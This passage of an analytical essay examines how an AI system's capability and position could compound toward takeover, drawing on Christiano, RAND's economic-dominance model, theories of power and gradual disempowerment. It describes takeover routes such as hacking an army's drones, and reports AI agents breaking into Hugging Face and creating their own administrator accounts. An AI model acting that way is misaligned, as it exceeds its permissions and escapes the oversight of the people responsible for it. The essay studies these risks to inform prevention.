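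Armed force also depends on equipment and people. A system that chose nuclear targets better than any general would be of little use to an owner with no warheads. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in an online reading group on Bostrom's book (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). The group was discussing a team with a billion-dollar budget, and another member, diegocaleiro, had suggested that the team could steal what others produced instead of having to outproduce them. Christiano answered that even if the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought AI was better suited to productive work than to war, which needs large investments in personnel and equipment. He therefore thought a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its property seized than to seize other people's.

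The size of the team matters to this argument, and large companies now invest billions in data centres alone. Christiano also accepted that a sudden, unexpected jump in capability could make a difference, as could a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research quickly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then have 90%. In reply, diegocaleiro wrote that an AI could combine theft, honest production and disrupting its opponents' coordination. His example was the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and disrupts the rest.

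Ability in a domain where resources hardly matter, such as hacking, can also supply the equipment needed in one where they matter a great deal, such as warfare. This becomes easier as more equipment runs on software. For example, an AI that took control of an army's drones by hacking would gain an armed force without building one. An army can make this harder by keeping its weapons off networks and requiring people to load and launch them.

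## How does capability become position over time, and position capability?

An AI that seized an army's drones by hacking would convert capability into position in a single step. Conversion in either direction is usually slower, and each round can make the next one easier. For example, a useful AI model brings in customers, who provide money and data that the developer uses to train a better model. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much each step adds to the next and how fast the gains wear off.

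### From capability to position

People usually grant position to a system because it is useful. A hospital chain lets an agent do its purchasing because the agent makes fewer mistakes than the old ordering desk, and each month without a shortage gives the chain a reason to hand over something else. An agent with no interest in power gains as much position through good work as one that is waiting for an opportunity to seize power. But position granted this way grows only as fast as people can agree contracts, approve budgets and hold committee meetings.

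A system can also trade for position by offering something it can make, such as software or forecasts, for something it lacks, such as servers or an introduction to a government buyer. The other party agrees, so the result is formally still a grant, but the system chooses what to ask for and negotiates the terms. Since a person or company has to hold the proceeds, the trade improves the system's own position only while that holder does what the system wants.

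The fastest way for an AI system to gain position is to take it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had administrator access within 13 hours, though they lost it within days. A failed theft also sets the system back more than a failed sale. A customer who turns down an offer may accept a better one next year, whereas a company that catches a system stealing passwords will probably shut it down and warn others.

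### From position to capability

Money and computing power let a developer train larger models and run existing ones for longer on a problem. When customers use a model, the developer also gets data on which answers they accepted and which they corrected. Economists call learning from this kind of experience "learning by doing".

Most deployed models have fixed weights, so a model doesn't get better just because more people use it. Improving it requires training a new one, and the developer decides whether to do that and on what data. OpenAI's research model was an exception because it was still in training while it had unauthorised internet access.

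Work on successor models may add the most to capability. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that improvements in AI software have the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. They think automating AI research could plausibly make this three to six times as fast, or a doubling every one or two months. If they are right, a system that does research inside one AI company could contribute far more to the capability of future models than one that serves thousands of shops, even though the second system's position is much more visible.

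### The loop as two equations

C is a system's capability and P is its position, both measured as a lead over the people and rival systems around it. A lead can shrink even if the system itself gets no worse. The simplest version of the loop is

dC/dt = bP − mC

dP/dt = gC − nP.

Here b is how much capability each unit of position adds per year, and g is how much position each unit of capability adds. The lead in capability fades at rate m as others catch up. The lead in position fades at rate n as people cancel permissions, close accounts or switch to a competitor.

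If m and n are both positive, the loop compounds when bg is greater than mn and dies out when bg is smaller. When m and n are equal, the long-run growth rate is √(bg) − m. For example, if both leads fade at 20% a year (m = n = 0.2), the system's advantage shrinks by about 10% a year when b and g are both 0.1. When they are both 0.3, it grows by about 10% a year and doubles roughly every seven years. When they are both 0.5, it doubles every 2.3 years.

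Because b and g are multiplied, a strong link can't make up for a missing one. A very capable system that nobody connects to anything has a g of zero, so its capability brings it no position. A widely used product has a b of zero if its developer never uses the proceeds to improve it. People can therefore stop the loop by breaking either link, unless the system can improve itself without gaining more position. For such a system, m is negative and capability grows whatever happens to P.

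These equations leave out bottlenecks. Demand for an AI may far exceed what existing data centres can serve, and new ones take years to build.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma added such a bottleneck to a similar loop. He modelled two rival economies, a leader and a follower, after the arrival of AI that can do any job a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening its lead until nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't imply that the leader could force anyone to obey it.

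The model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- Δx, the gap in technology, or how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- Δz, the gap in deployment, or how much AI each economy has put to work.
- Δh, the gap in the hardware available to run AI.
- Δy, the gap in income per person.

Each gap is a difference between logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, and a gap of 0.5 means that the leader has about 1.65 times as much as the follower. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

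dΔx/dt = λₓΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λ_zΔz − τ × max(0, Δz − Δh)

dΔh/dt = μΔy + λₕΔh.

β measures learning by doing, ρ measures how much better technology speeds up deployment, and μ measures how much of an income lead the leader turns into hardware. The λs are usually negative and represent the follower catching up. The term with τ slows deployment when it outruns the hardware. At that point the leader learns only from the AI it can actually run, so Δh replaces Δz in the first equation.

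When hardware is plentiful and λₓ is negative, the lead compounds if βρ exceeds λₓλ_z, the same condition as in the two-equation loop. When hardware is short and investment responds quickly, the lead compounds if βμ exceeds λₓ(λₕ + μ). The table applies both conditions to three of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios.

| Scenario | Hardware plentiful: βρ and λₓλ_z | Hardware short: βμ and λₓ(λₕ + μ) | What happens to the lead |
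|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.063 | 0.0005 < 0.060 | It disappears |
| Stable gap | 0.080 > 0.023 | 0.010 < 0.015 | It persists but stays limited |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | It runs away |

In the stable-gap scenario, a hardware shortage keeps the lead from compounding. In the flywheel scenario, the leader reinvests so much of its income that the shortage hurts the follower more, which protects the leader.

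Sytsma calls this second kind of growth accumulation-driven because it works through income, investment and experience. Growth is frontier-driven if λₓ is positive, which means that better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI.

He ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges and a head start of between three months and two years. The lead eventually disappeared in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead grew, but did affect how large it became. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached the 100-fold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a two-year head start.

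Of the 2,024 runs that reached that gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λₓ. Of the other 82, 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware and only two through the flywheel of deployment and learning alone. Most flywheels ran short of hardware as deployment grew.

The 96% depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight had a technology lead that fed itself, which is enough to make the lead grow. He got the upper limit from Eth and Davidson's estimates by assuming that automated research would be four times as fast, that half of software progress would matter for the economy, and that a quarter of the gain would stay with the leader. With software growing at a rate of 1.4 a year, this gives

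0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounded down. If only a tenth of the gain stayed with the leader, the limit would be 0.21. So we can use the simulations to see how a lead might become permanent, but they don't tell us how likely that is. Sytsma himself says they aren't forecasts.

He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's chips, its hardware investment and its ability to learn from deployment, prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the accumulation-driven cases but only 12% of the frontier-driven ones. Keeping the leader's products out of other markets never prevented the gap in more than 19% of cases. The accumulation-driven results come from only about 80 runs. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years on the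 frontier-driven path and 14.5 years on the accumulation-driven one. Weak measures taken early were generally more effective than strong measures taken late.

### What carries over from economies to AI systems

Sytsma assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend, so his model can't show an AI taking over. The model also gives each economy control of its own income. A government can decide to spend that income on data centres, but an AI that earned the same amount would need its owner's consent. Other people therefore largely decide μ for an AI system, and they could set it to zero. The follower in the model also can't switch the leader off, whereas people can switch off most AI systems today.

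But the conditions for growth don't depend on who is competing. If using an AI brings in money and its owner spends that money on hardware and better models, the AI's position and capability can both keep growing without any breakthrough in self-improvement. The owner may have good reason to do this, especially if a rival is doing it too. A country that feared falling behind might give its AI systems more access and check them less than it would without rivals.

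### How fast each side is moving

Capability has recently grown much faster than most organisations have changed. For example, models improved sharply on AISI's self-replication tests, and Eth and Davidson's estimate of software progress implies a fourfold gain each year. Adoption by American firms is also growing, but from a low level. According to a WeWork analysis of Census data, reported in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, 17.7% of US businesses used AI in January 2026 and 21.7% in July. At that pace, the share would double in about 20 months.

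We can't subtract one of these speeds from the other, because a share of firms can't exceed 100% and a fourfold gain in effective computing power doesn't make a model four times as useful. Longer comparisons are also affected by a change in the survey question. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and started asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of the apparent increase between 2025 and 2026 therefore comes from the broader question.

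The level of adoption also depends on what counts:

- The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at between 17% and 20% of firms from December 2025 to May 2026.
- Large firms use AI more, so the share is higher if each firm counts in proportion to its staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, gives 18% of firms but 32% on this basis for the months around the end of 2025.
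- The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product as of September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers may not be typical.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

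None of these numbers measures how much access or authority an AI has once a firm adopts it. A shop that asks a chatbot to write its advertisements counts the same as a bank that lets an agent move money. The evidence suggests that most use is still shallow. More than two thirds of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

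The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme for small businesses. Although 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. The share of AI users that applied it to financial analysis and planning had risen from 18% to 42% in two years, so some of the use was becoming more consequential. About three quarters of the users had no formal policy on employees' use of AI. In those firms, employees may be giving AI access that the owner doesn't know about.

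AI's position lags behind its capability in most of the economy, and the depth of adoption lags behind its breadth. The lag is longest in trades such as retail, where Princeton Info's *Census Bureau: AI takes a bigger role in business* reports an adoption rate of about 14%, compared with 39.7% in the information sector. It also reports that 38.5% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in June 2026, compared with 19.8% of firms with one to four.

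The lag is probably shortest inside AI companies, because they can give a new model to their own engineers without first finding a customer. If so, position grows fastest where it also increases capability most. National adoption figures would be a poor warning of trouble there, because a few AI companies could automate most of their research without noticeably changing the share of American firms that use AI.

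### How a new model inherits its predecessor's position

Position can outlast the model that acquired it, as it did when Anthropic put newer models in charge of its office shop. With other software, too, a company typically gives permissions to an account, which keeps them when the developer changes the model behind it. The product also usually keeps its name, its users and their habits.

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists stop checking an agent's orders after two years of good service, and the supplier installs a new model every six months. If the pharmacists started the count again with each model, no model would get more than a quarter of the way to full trust. If they counted all service under the same product name, the model installed at the end of the second year would have their full trust on its first day, because of the four earlier models' work.

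Capability can therefore jump while position stays the same. If takeover potential is the product of the two, the jump raises it most where position is already high. The hospital may have been right that the original model was too weak to misuse its logins, but that judgement doesn't apply to the new model, and the hospital may never be asked to reassess.

When new models inherit the position of earlier ones, some routes to power become harder. A model that spent several years building trust would be building it for a successor, which might have different goals. But inheritance also makes sudden misuse easier, because a new model can immediately use the trust its predecessors built. Models can inherit stolen position too, as when later agents at OpenAI used material that earlier ones had left on a server.

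The slow spread of AI through the economy therefore offers less protection than the adoption figures suggest. It limits how quickly a system can enter a new firm, but a firm that already uses the product may get the next model in an overnight update. Developers test new models before release, and some customers can stay on an older version for a while. A hospital could also check each new model's orders for the first few months, though it would lose some of the time the upgrade was supposed to save.

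### Can people copy what works?

The loop can also work for people, who may be able to use their own AI systems to copy any successful strategy that a hostile AI finds. The idea of copying an opponent's strategy comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move is never a disadvantage. Suppose the player who goes second had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and use that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

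In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applies this to competition between people and AI systems with other goals. He considers the assumption that, for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. Under this assumption, if hostile AI systems started with 1% of the world's resources, people would end up with about 99% of the influence. The outcome then depends mainly on the starting position, because people have equally capable AI of their own.

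Small differences in growth would undermine the conclusion. If the hostile systems' resources grew by 20% a year and everyone else's by 10%, the two would be equal after about 53 years. If the hostile systems' resources doubled every year, it would take less than eight. The assumption can fail in several ways:

- People may not have equally capable AI that does what they want. If nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, people can't safely copy a strategy that relies on a very capable system.
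- Some strategies don't work in reverse. An AI could release a disease that kills people, but people can't infect an AI with it.
- People spend resources on the present. If they used half of theirs that way, the hostile systems' share of what was left for the long term would rise from 1% to about 2%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic argument. Wei Dai, a critic of the post, replied that people might on reflection wish they had cared more about the long term, in which case the loss could be large.
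- People make mistakes. Wei Dai argued that an AI that respected its user's short-term wishes would also respect the user's errors, and so do worse than one that planned for itself. Christiano answered that the user could ask the AI for something much broader than a particular business plan, such as lasting influence that the user can direct later.
- One side's gain may not equal the other's loss. A participant in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* thinks that competition over long-run resources would mostly be a contest for fixed shares if people had solved alignment, but mentions vacuum decay as an exception. This is a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, so an actor able to cause it could ruin the future for everyone without winning any of it.

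People could also give their advantage away. Christiano worries that some will hand resources to an AI with goals that differ from theirs because it seems like a good idea at the time. An AI that gained resources this way wouldn't need a strategy that people couldn't copy.

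## What do theories of power say about an AI's position?

When people hand resources to an AI, they may be giving power to the system, to the company that runs it, or to neither. Sociologists, political scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about how power relates to resources and who can hold power. Most wrote about people, but their definitions affect what we should count as an AI's position and how we could measure it.

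### Ability, ableness and two fallacies

Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), distinguished ability from ableness. A person's abilities are what she can do in suitable conditions, and her ableness is what she can do in her actual conditions. A good swimmer locked in a cell still has the ability to swim but not the ableness. An AI's capability is close to ability. What Sharkey and colleagues call its contextual capabilities are close to ableness, because they depend on the AI's present access.

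Morriss also described two common mistakes about power. The "exercise fallacy" equates power with its use. A bottle of whisky has the power to make people drunk even if nobody drinks it, and an AI may be able to cut off a hospital's supplies without ever having done so. The "vehicle fallacy" equates power with whatever gives rise to it. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not itself the power. Equating an AI's power with its passwords, servers and money commits this fallacy, because what these resources make possible depends on which system holds them.

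The political scientist Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replied that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if we measure the resources relative to what other people have. His example is money, whose power depends on how it is distributed. Suppose an AI has £1 million to spend at an auction of computer servers. If the other bidders have £500,000 each, the AI can outbid any of them, but if one of them has £2 million, the AI may get nothing. Dowding concluded that strategy is part of the concept of power, because what a resource can do depends on how others could respond. An inventory of an AI's position is therefore more informative if it also records the resources of the AI's likely opponents.

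### Power as a change in what others do

The sociologist Max Weber, as quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying power*, defined power as people's chance of realising their own will in a social action even if others resist. An AI's takeover potential is an extreme case of such power, the chance of gaining control of the world even if humanity resists.

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned a similar idea into a measure. Imagine that a man stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes the same drivers turn off the road does have power. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. The amount is

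M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B does it if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't act. If the Senate has a 40% chance of raising taxes after the president appeals for it on television and a 10% chance without the appeal, M is 0.3.

Suppose a hospital's purchasing director accepts 95% of an AI agent's recommendations. If he would have picked the same supplier 90% of the time without its advice, M is only 0.05, even though the agent seems to run the department. If he would have made the same choice 20% of the time, M is 0.75. The hospital could estimate M by withholding the recommendation on some randomly chosen orders.

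Even then, a low M wouldn't prove that the agent had little power. It might have recommended only suppliers the director already liked, and it would be the exercise fallacy again to conclude that the agent couldn't influence him more. Testers would also have to make it recommend suppliers he would normally reject.

Dahl separated the amount of power from its base, means and scope. The base is the resources an actor can exploit, such as the president's veto. It has no effect until the actor uses some means, such as threatening to veto a bill. The scope is the range of responses the actor can produce in others. Acquired position resembles a base, and using it well takes capability.

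These parts don't combine into a single score. Dahl could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He saw no valid way to say who had more power, because the two cases differed in what people did, how many of them did it and how much the probability of their doing it changed. Comparing an AI that advises one president with an AI that schedules a million deliveries raises the same difficulty.

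His definition also misses some of what an AI might do in a takeover. Morriss and Pansardi, in *Power*, discuss the distinction between power-to, the ability to bring something about, and power-over, which is power over somebody else. A system that copies its weights to a rented server has shown power-to, although it may not yet have changed anybody's behaviour. A measure of influence over people would therefore miss this kind of acquired position until the system used it.

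### Emerson's rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relationship and not of a person or group. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so "X has power" is empty until we say over whom. His rule is

P(A over B) = D(B on A),

where P is power and D is dependence. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B cares about what A provides and falls as B gains alternatives, once we count what the alternatives cost. Emerson specified only the direction of these effects and left the exact formula to experiment.

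Suppose a chain of hospitals rents its purchasing agent from an AI supplier, and we measure each side's dependence by the money it would lose in the first year if the contract ended. The agent saves the chain £10 million a year. A rival product would save £9 million, but switching to it would cost £3 million, so the chain would lose £4 million (10 − (9 − 3)). The supplier would lose £0.5 million before it found another customer. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage, which here is £3.5 million in the supplier's favour.

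| Situation | Chain's loss if the contract ends (£ million) | Supplier's loss (£ million) | Supplier's power advantage (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| The rival closes and nothing replaces it | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| The chain gives up half the work the agent does | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| The chain keeps the rival product ready, cutting the switching cost to £0.5 million | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
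| The supplier comes to value the chain as a showcase customer | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ten chains bargain together, so the supplier can't quickly replace them | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last four rows correspond to the four ways Emerson says an unequal relationship can become more balanced. The weaker side can want less, find alternatives, make itself more valuable to the stronger side, or join with others to deny the stronger side its alternatives.

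When the rival closes, the supplier's power over the chain more than doubles, although the agent has gained no new ability, login or money. So a position can grow because of what happens to somebody else, and a list of permissions wouldn't show the change. Capability matters in this scheme mainly as a lead over the alternatives. A highly capable agent with five equally capable rivals gives its supplier little power over any customer. Emerson made a similar point about baseball, where a team may value its pitcher above its centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, not because pitching matters more.

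The supplier could also use its advantage to get something other than money. Suppose it asks the chain to give the agent access to payroll. If the chain would pay less than £4 million to avoid the risk, it does better to agree than to leave. The dependence created by the first grant of position then leads to another grant.

Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable, because using an advantage gives the weaker side a reason to restore the balance. But the weaker side may instead change its values so that the stronger side's demands hurt less, which he called cost reduction. The hospital's managers might decide that keeping payroll separate was never important. They would feel better about the arrangement but be just as exposed to the next demand.

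His account of authority helps explain the limits of granted position. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean orders the lecturer to polish his car, the faculty will side with the lecturer. Similarly, staff will carry out the hospital agent's orders for bandages because the hospital backs them, but they have no such reason to obey if it tells them to falsify a safety report. A stolen administrator's password brings no such support but works without it.

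### Lukes's three dimensions

Dahl looked for power in people's observable behavior. Lukes (2005; first edition 1974) argued in *Power* that this approach misses some of the most effective kinds of power. He distinguished three dimensions.

The first dimension is prevailing when people openly disagree. The agent has this kind of power if its choice of supplier regularly wins when the head pharmacist wants a different one. An AI would need either formal authority to decide or deference from people who have that authority. This dimension is the easiest to check because the disagreement and the decision are both on record.

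The second is control over which questions come up for decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz proposed it in 1962 as a criticism of studies that looked only at decisions. According to *Lukes on power* (2010), they included barriers to public discussion that a person or group creates "consciously or unconsciously". The hospital's agent would hold this power if it drew up the shortlist. A committee might freely choose among three suppliers and never learn that there was a fourth. An AI can do this without the authority to decide anything, as long as it has a place in the process before the decision. To detect it, somebody would have to record the options that the agent left out.

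The third dimension is power over what people believe and want. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) quotes Lukes's suggestion that the supreme exercise of power may be "to get others to have the desires you want them to have". Nobody objects, so an observer may find no conflict. To have this kind of power, an AI would have to influence people's preferences for a long time, or at least until they had made a decision that was hard to undo. Hackenburg and colleagues still found a small effect on opinions months after a single conversation, which is modest evidence of this kind of power over single issues.

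Domination is hard to tell from an honest change of mind. Lukes originally answered that power works against people's real interests, but an observer then has to decide what those interests are. If the purchasing director comes to prefer automated ordering after two years with an agent, he may have learned that it works better, or the agent may have shown him only the favourable evidence. Controlled experiments can show that an AI caused a change in preference, but not whether the person should welcome the change.

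Lukes later conceded that his 1974 definition had confused power with its exercise. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, argued that this concession undermined the original argument and that Lukes could rescue it only by accepting that he wasn't using a concept of power at all. *Lukes on power* argues that he comes closer to analysing the meaning of the word than to explaining how power works in society. His scheme still helps identify where an AI's influence might escape notice, but not how large that influence is.

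### Strange's four structures

The political economist Susan Strange used the term "structural power" for the power to shape the framework within which everyone else must act, which interested her more than who wins a particular decision. In *States and Markets* (1988), she located this power in four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. An AI would need different means to hold power in each.

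- Security. Whoever protects others from violence can set the terms of that protection. An AI might gain this power by controlling weapons, or by becoming the only effective defence against attacks on computer networks. It would also need some say over whom to protect. A system that guards every bank on its owner's instructions has an important job but doesn't set the terms.
- Production. This structure determines what people make, by what methods and for whom. An agent that plans the shifts in one warehouse has influence over that warehouse. To hold structural power, it would have to set methods or standards that competing firms also had to follow.
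- Finance. Strange emphasised the ability to create credit, which is different from having cash. An AI with £10 million can buy things until the money runs out. An AI that decided which companies could borrow would influence what those companies did with other people's money.
- Knowledge. Power here comes from deciding which knowledge people look for, how they store it and who has access to it. An AI might hold it if most scientists relied on the same system to choose experiments and judge the results, and had no practical way to check its choices.

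These structures can reinforce each other. A lender can decide which laboratories get built, for example, and a laboratory may discover a weapon that changes who can offer protection. But an actor can take part in all four without having structural power. A bank's software may reject thousands of loans by applying criteria that the bank's managers wrote and can change at any time.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* applies Strange's theory to AI and finds structural power in the control of finance, supply chains, cloud platforms, technical standards and regulation. A country can use AI widely and still have little control over these. On this account, the companies and governments that control them hold the power, and the AI is part of what they control.

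### Does the power belong to the AI or to its provider?

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses the term "algorithmic intermediaries" for computer systems through which people deal with each other, such as social networks, search engines and chatbots. Unlike an ordinary telephone line, an algorithmic intermediary monitors the relationships it carries and can change them as they happen, for instance by choosing which friend's message appears first. It therefore exercises something like Lukes's second dimension of power over millions of people at once.

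But Lazar doesn't conclude that the software is a separate holder of power. He writes that relations between a person and a bot can so far be reduced to relations between the user and the people who design or deploy the bot, though he adds that generative AI may change this. Parviz Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, similarly argues that AI agents don't remove the struggle for power inside a company, but move the main source of leverage to whoever sets an agent's objectives and permissions. He hasn't yet tested this proposed framework in a real organisation.

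The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) gives a more detailed version of this view in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*. He studies AI companions, which people use as friends or partners, and says that the provider has constitutive control over them. The provider determines how a companion responds, can alter those responses without the companion's consent or resistance, and can end the companion's existence. An employer or therapist may influence a human friend, but no outsider has all three powers over her.

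Lange gives several examples. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app Replika, and users who had spent months or years with a companion found it cold or said it was a different person. In April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT much more flattering overnight, then reversed the change within days. Users could not prevent either change from inside their conversations. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes such relationships as "layered", because the provider shapes what looks like a conversation between two parties.

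If Lange is right, much of the trust people place in an AI is part of the provider's position. A million people may rely on a companion's advice, but the company can change that advice tomorrow. The provider may also be several companies. Lange points out that one companion can combine a model, instructions, filters and a memory from different suppliers, and somebody could change how it behaves by revising any of these parts.

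This is a strong argument about who can change an AI, but it doesn't show that the AI has no power over its users. In Emerson's theory, a person can dominate one party while submitting to another. A prison guard, for example, has power over prisoners even though the governor can dismiss him. An AI's power is less secure than the guard's, because its provider can retrain it, whereas the governor can't rewrite the guard's personality. But as long as nobody intervenes, the AI can still change what people do.

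Whether anyone would intervene depends on the provider's ableness as well as its ability. OpenAI had the technical means to stop its agents throughout their attack on Hugging Face, but it learned they were responsible only after the attack had largely ended. Lange limits his argument to systems that can't resist their providers. OpenAI's agents don't fully meet that description because they created their own administrator accounts, even though OpenAI eventually shut them down.

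Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further in *The Digital Gorilla*. They argue that policymakers should treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They point to systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out trades with little human involvement. They don't claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood. We already find it useful to say that companies have power, even though companies aren't conscious either.

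The comparison with companies weakens the argument that an AI can't hold power because people build and run it. People build and run every company too, as Lazar acknowledges. But the examples don't show that the AI's aims ever prevail over the owner's. A system that rejects a loan application in a second, on criteria the bank chose, may greatly affect the applicant without taking any power from the bank. Better evidence would be a case where a system worked toward an outcome its owner didn't want, and the owner knew this but couldn't prevent it.

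### Influence without intention

Weber's definition refers to people's will, so someone who doubts that an AI has a will could say that it has influence but no power. Dahl's measure doesn't require a will. If a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the request always makes the boy go swimming instead, M is negative, and the father has influenced his son in a way he didn't want. Dahl restricted his theory to relations among people to keep the subject manageable, and he gave no argument that machines couldn't have power.

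Emerson explains how domination can arise without a plan. Two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, so they take turns choosing the game. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B even if none of the children understands why. An AI supplier could come to dominate a hospital in the same way after a competitor closed, even if no one at the supplier intended it. In *On power and responsibility*, the political theorist Clarissa Hayward (2006) argues that relations of domination can exist even if we can't hold any identifiable person morally responsible for creating them. She adds that the people whose actions helped produce such a relation still have a duty to try to understand and change it.

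The disagreement is partly about why we want to know who has power. Morriss pointed out that people ask about power for practical reasons, to find out what others could do to them, as well as for moral reasons, to decide whom to hold responsible. If a hospital's AI orders the wrong drug, the owners may be responsible even though they never intended it. But someone who wants to prevent a takeover needs to answer the practical question, and knowing who legally owns the system doesn't answer it. When we estimate takeover potential, we already assume that the AI tries to take control, so we don't need to decide whether it has intentions now. Unintended influence matters for other outcomes, including gradual disempowerment, where people lose influence step by step without any attempt to seize it.

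An owner can also keep every formal power over an AI and still follow its lead. Dahl describes a corporation whose president announces new policies and immediately gets the top officials to comply. He seems to run the company, but an investigator discovers that the head of sales first suggested every one of those policies to him. If an AI company's managers relied on their own AI to tell them when it needed retraining or closer supervision, they could alter or withdraw the AI at any time, but its advice might determine whether they did.

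## Can people lose control to an AI of modest ability because too much depends on it?

People may be unable to remove an AI that is no cleverer than they are, because they have forgotten how to do its work or because stopping it would do too much damage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity as a whole could lose control in roughly this way, as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, always in roles that people have given it.

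Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will become more competitive than people in almost every role, so their argument doesn't quite start from modest ability. But competitiveness depends partly on price. An agent that does a clerk's job nine tenths as well for a hundredth of the cost will replace a lot of clerks. The argument also doesn't require any single system to have the skill at hacking or strategy needed to seize power.

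### The economy, culture and the state

People influence large institutions partly through explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions can't function without them. A factory owner who needs workers has a reason to care whether they are healthy and willing to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence.

In the economy, workers can strike or leave, and they spend their wages on things they want. A firm that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors have to follow. As wages shrink relative to the whole economy, so does the share of production that serves ordinary people. People might not notice for some time. Suppose wage earners' share of spending falls from 80% to 10% while the economy grows to ten times its size. They can buy 25% more than before, but they no longer decide most of what gets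 made. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has so far depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to lose followers. AI systems can write, select and spread material without anyone having to live by it, which may weaken this check. Material that exploits human weaknesses could then spread faster than people learn to resist it.

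Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep enough of them cooperating, and a regime may fall when its troops refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and automated systems did the policing and paperwork, a government could manage without most people's cooperation. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because a ruler who lives on oil revenue needs taxpayers' consent less. Elections might continue, but the losers would have less reason to accept the results.

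Each loss removes a means of resisting the others. Workers who had lost their jobs could vote for a government that promised to restrain AI companies, but that government would rely on the same companies for revenue. They could campaign to change public opinion, but AI systems would choose much of what the public read. A boycott would achieve little if their spending no longer mattered.

The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden from the economy to the state. People who once supported themselves would depend on whoever controlled the payments, while the state depended less and less on them.

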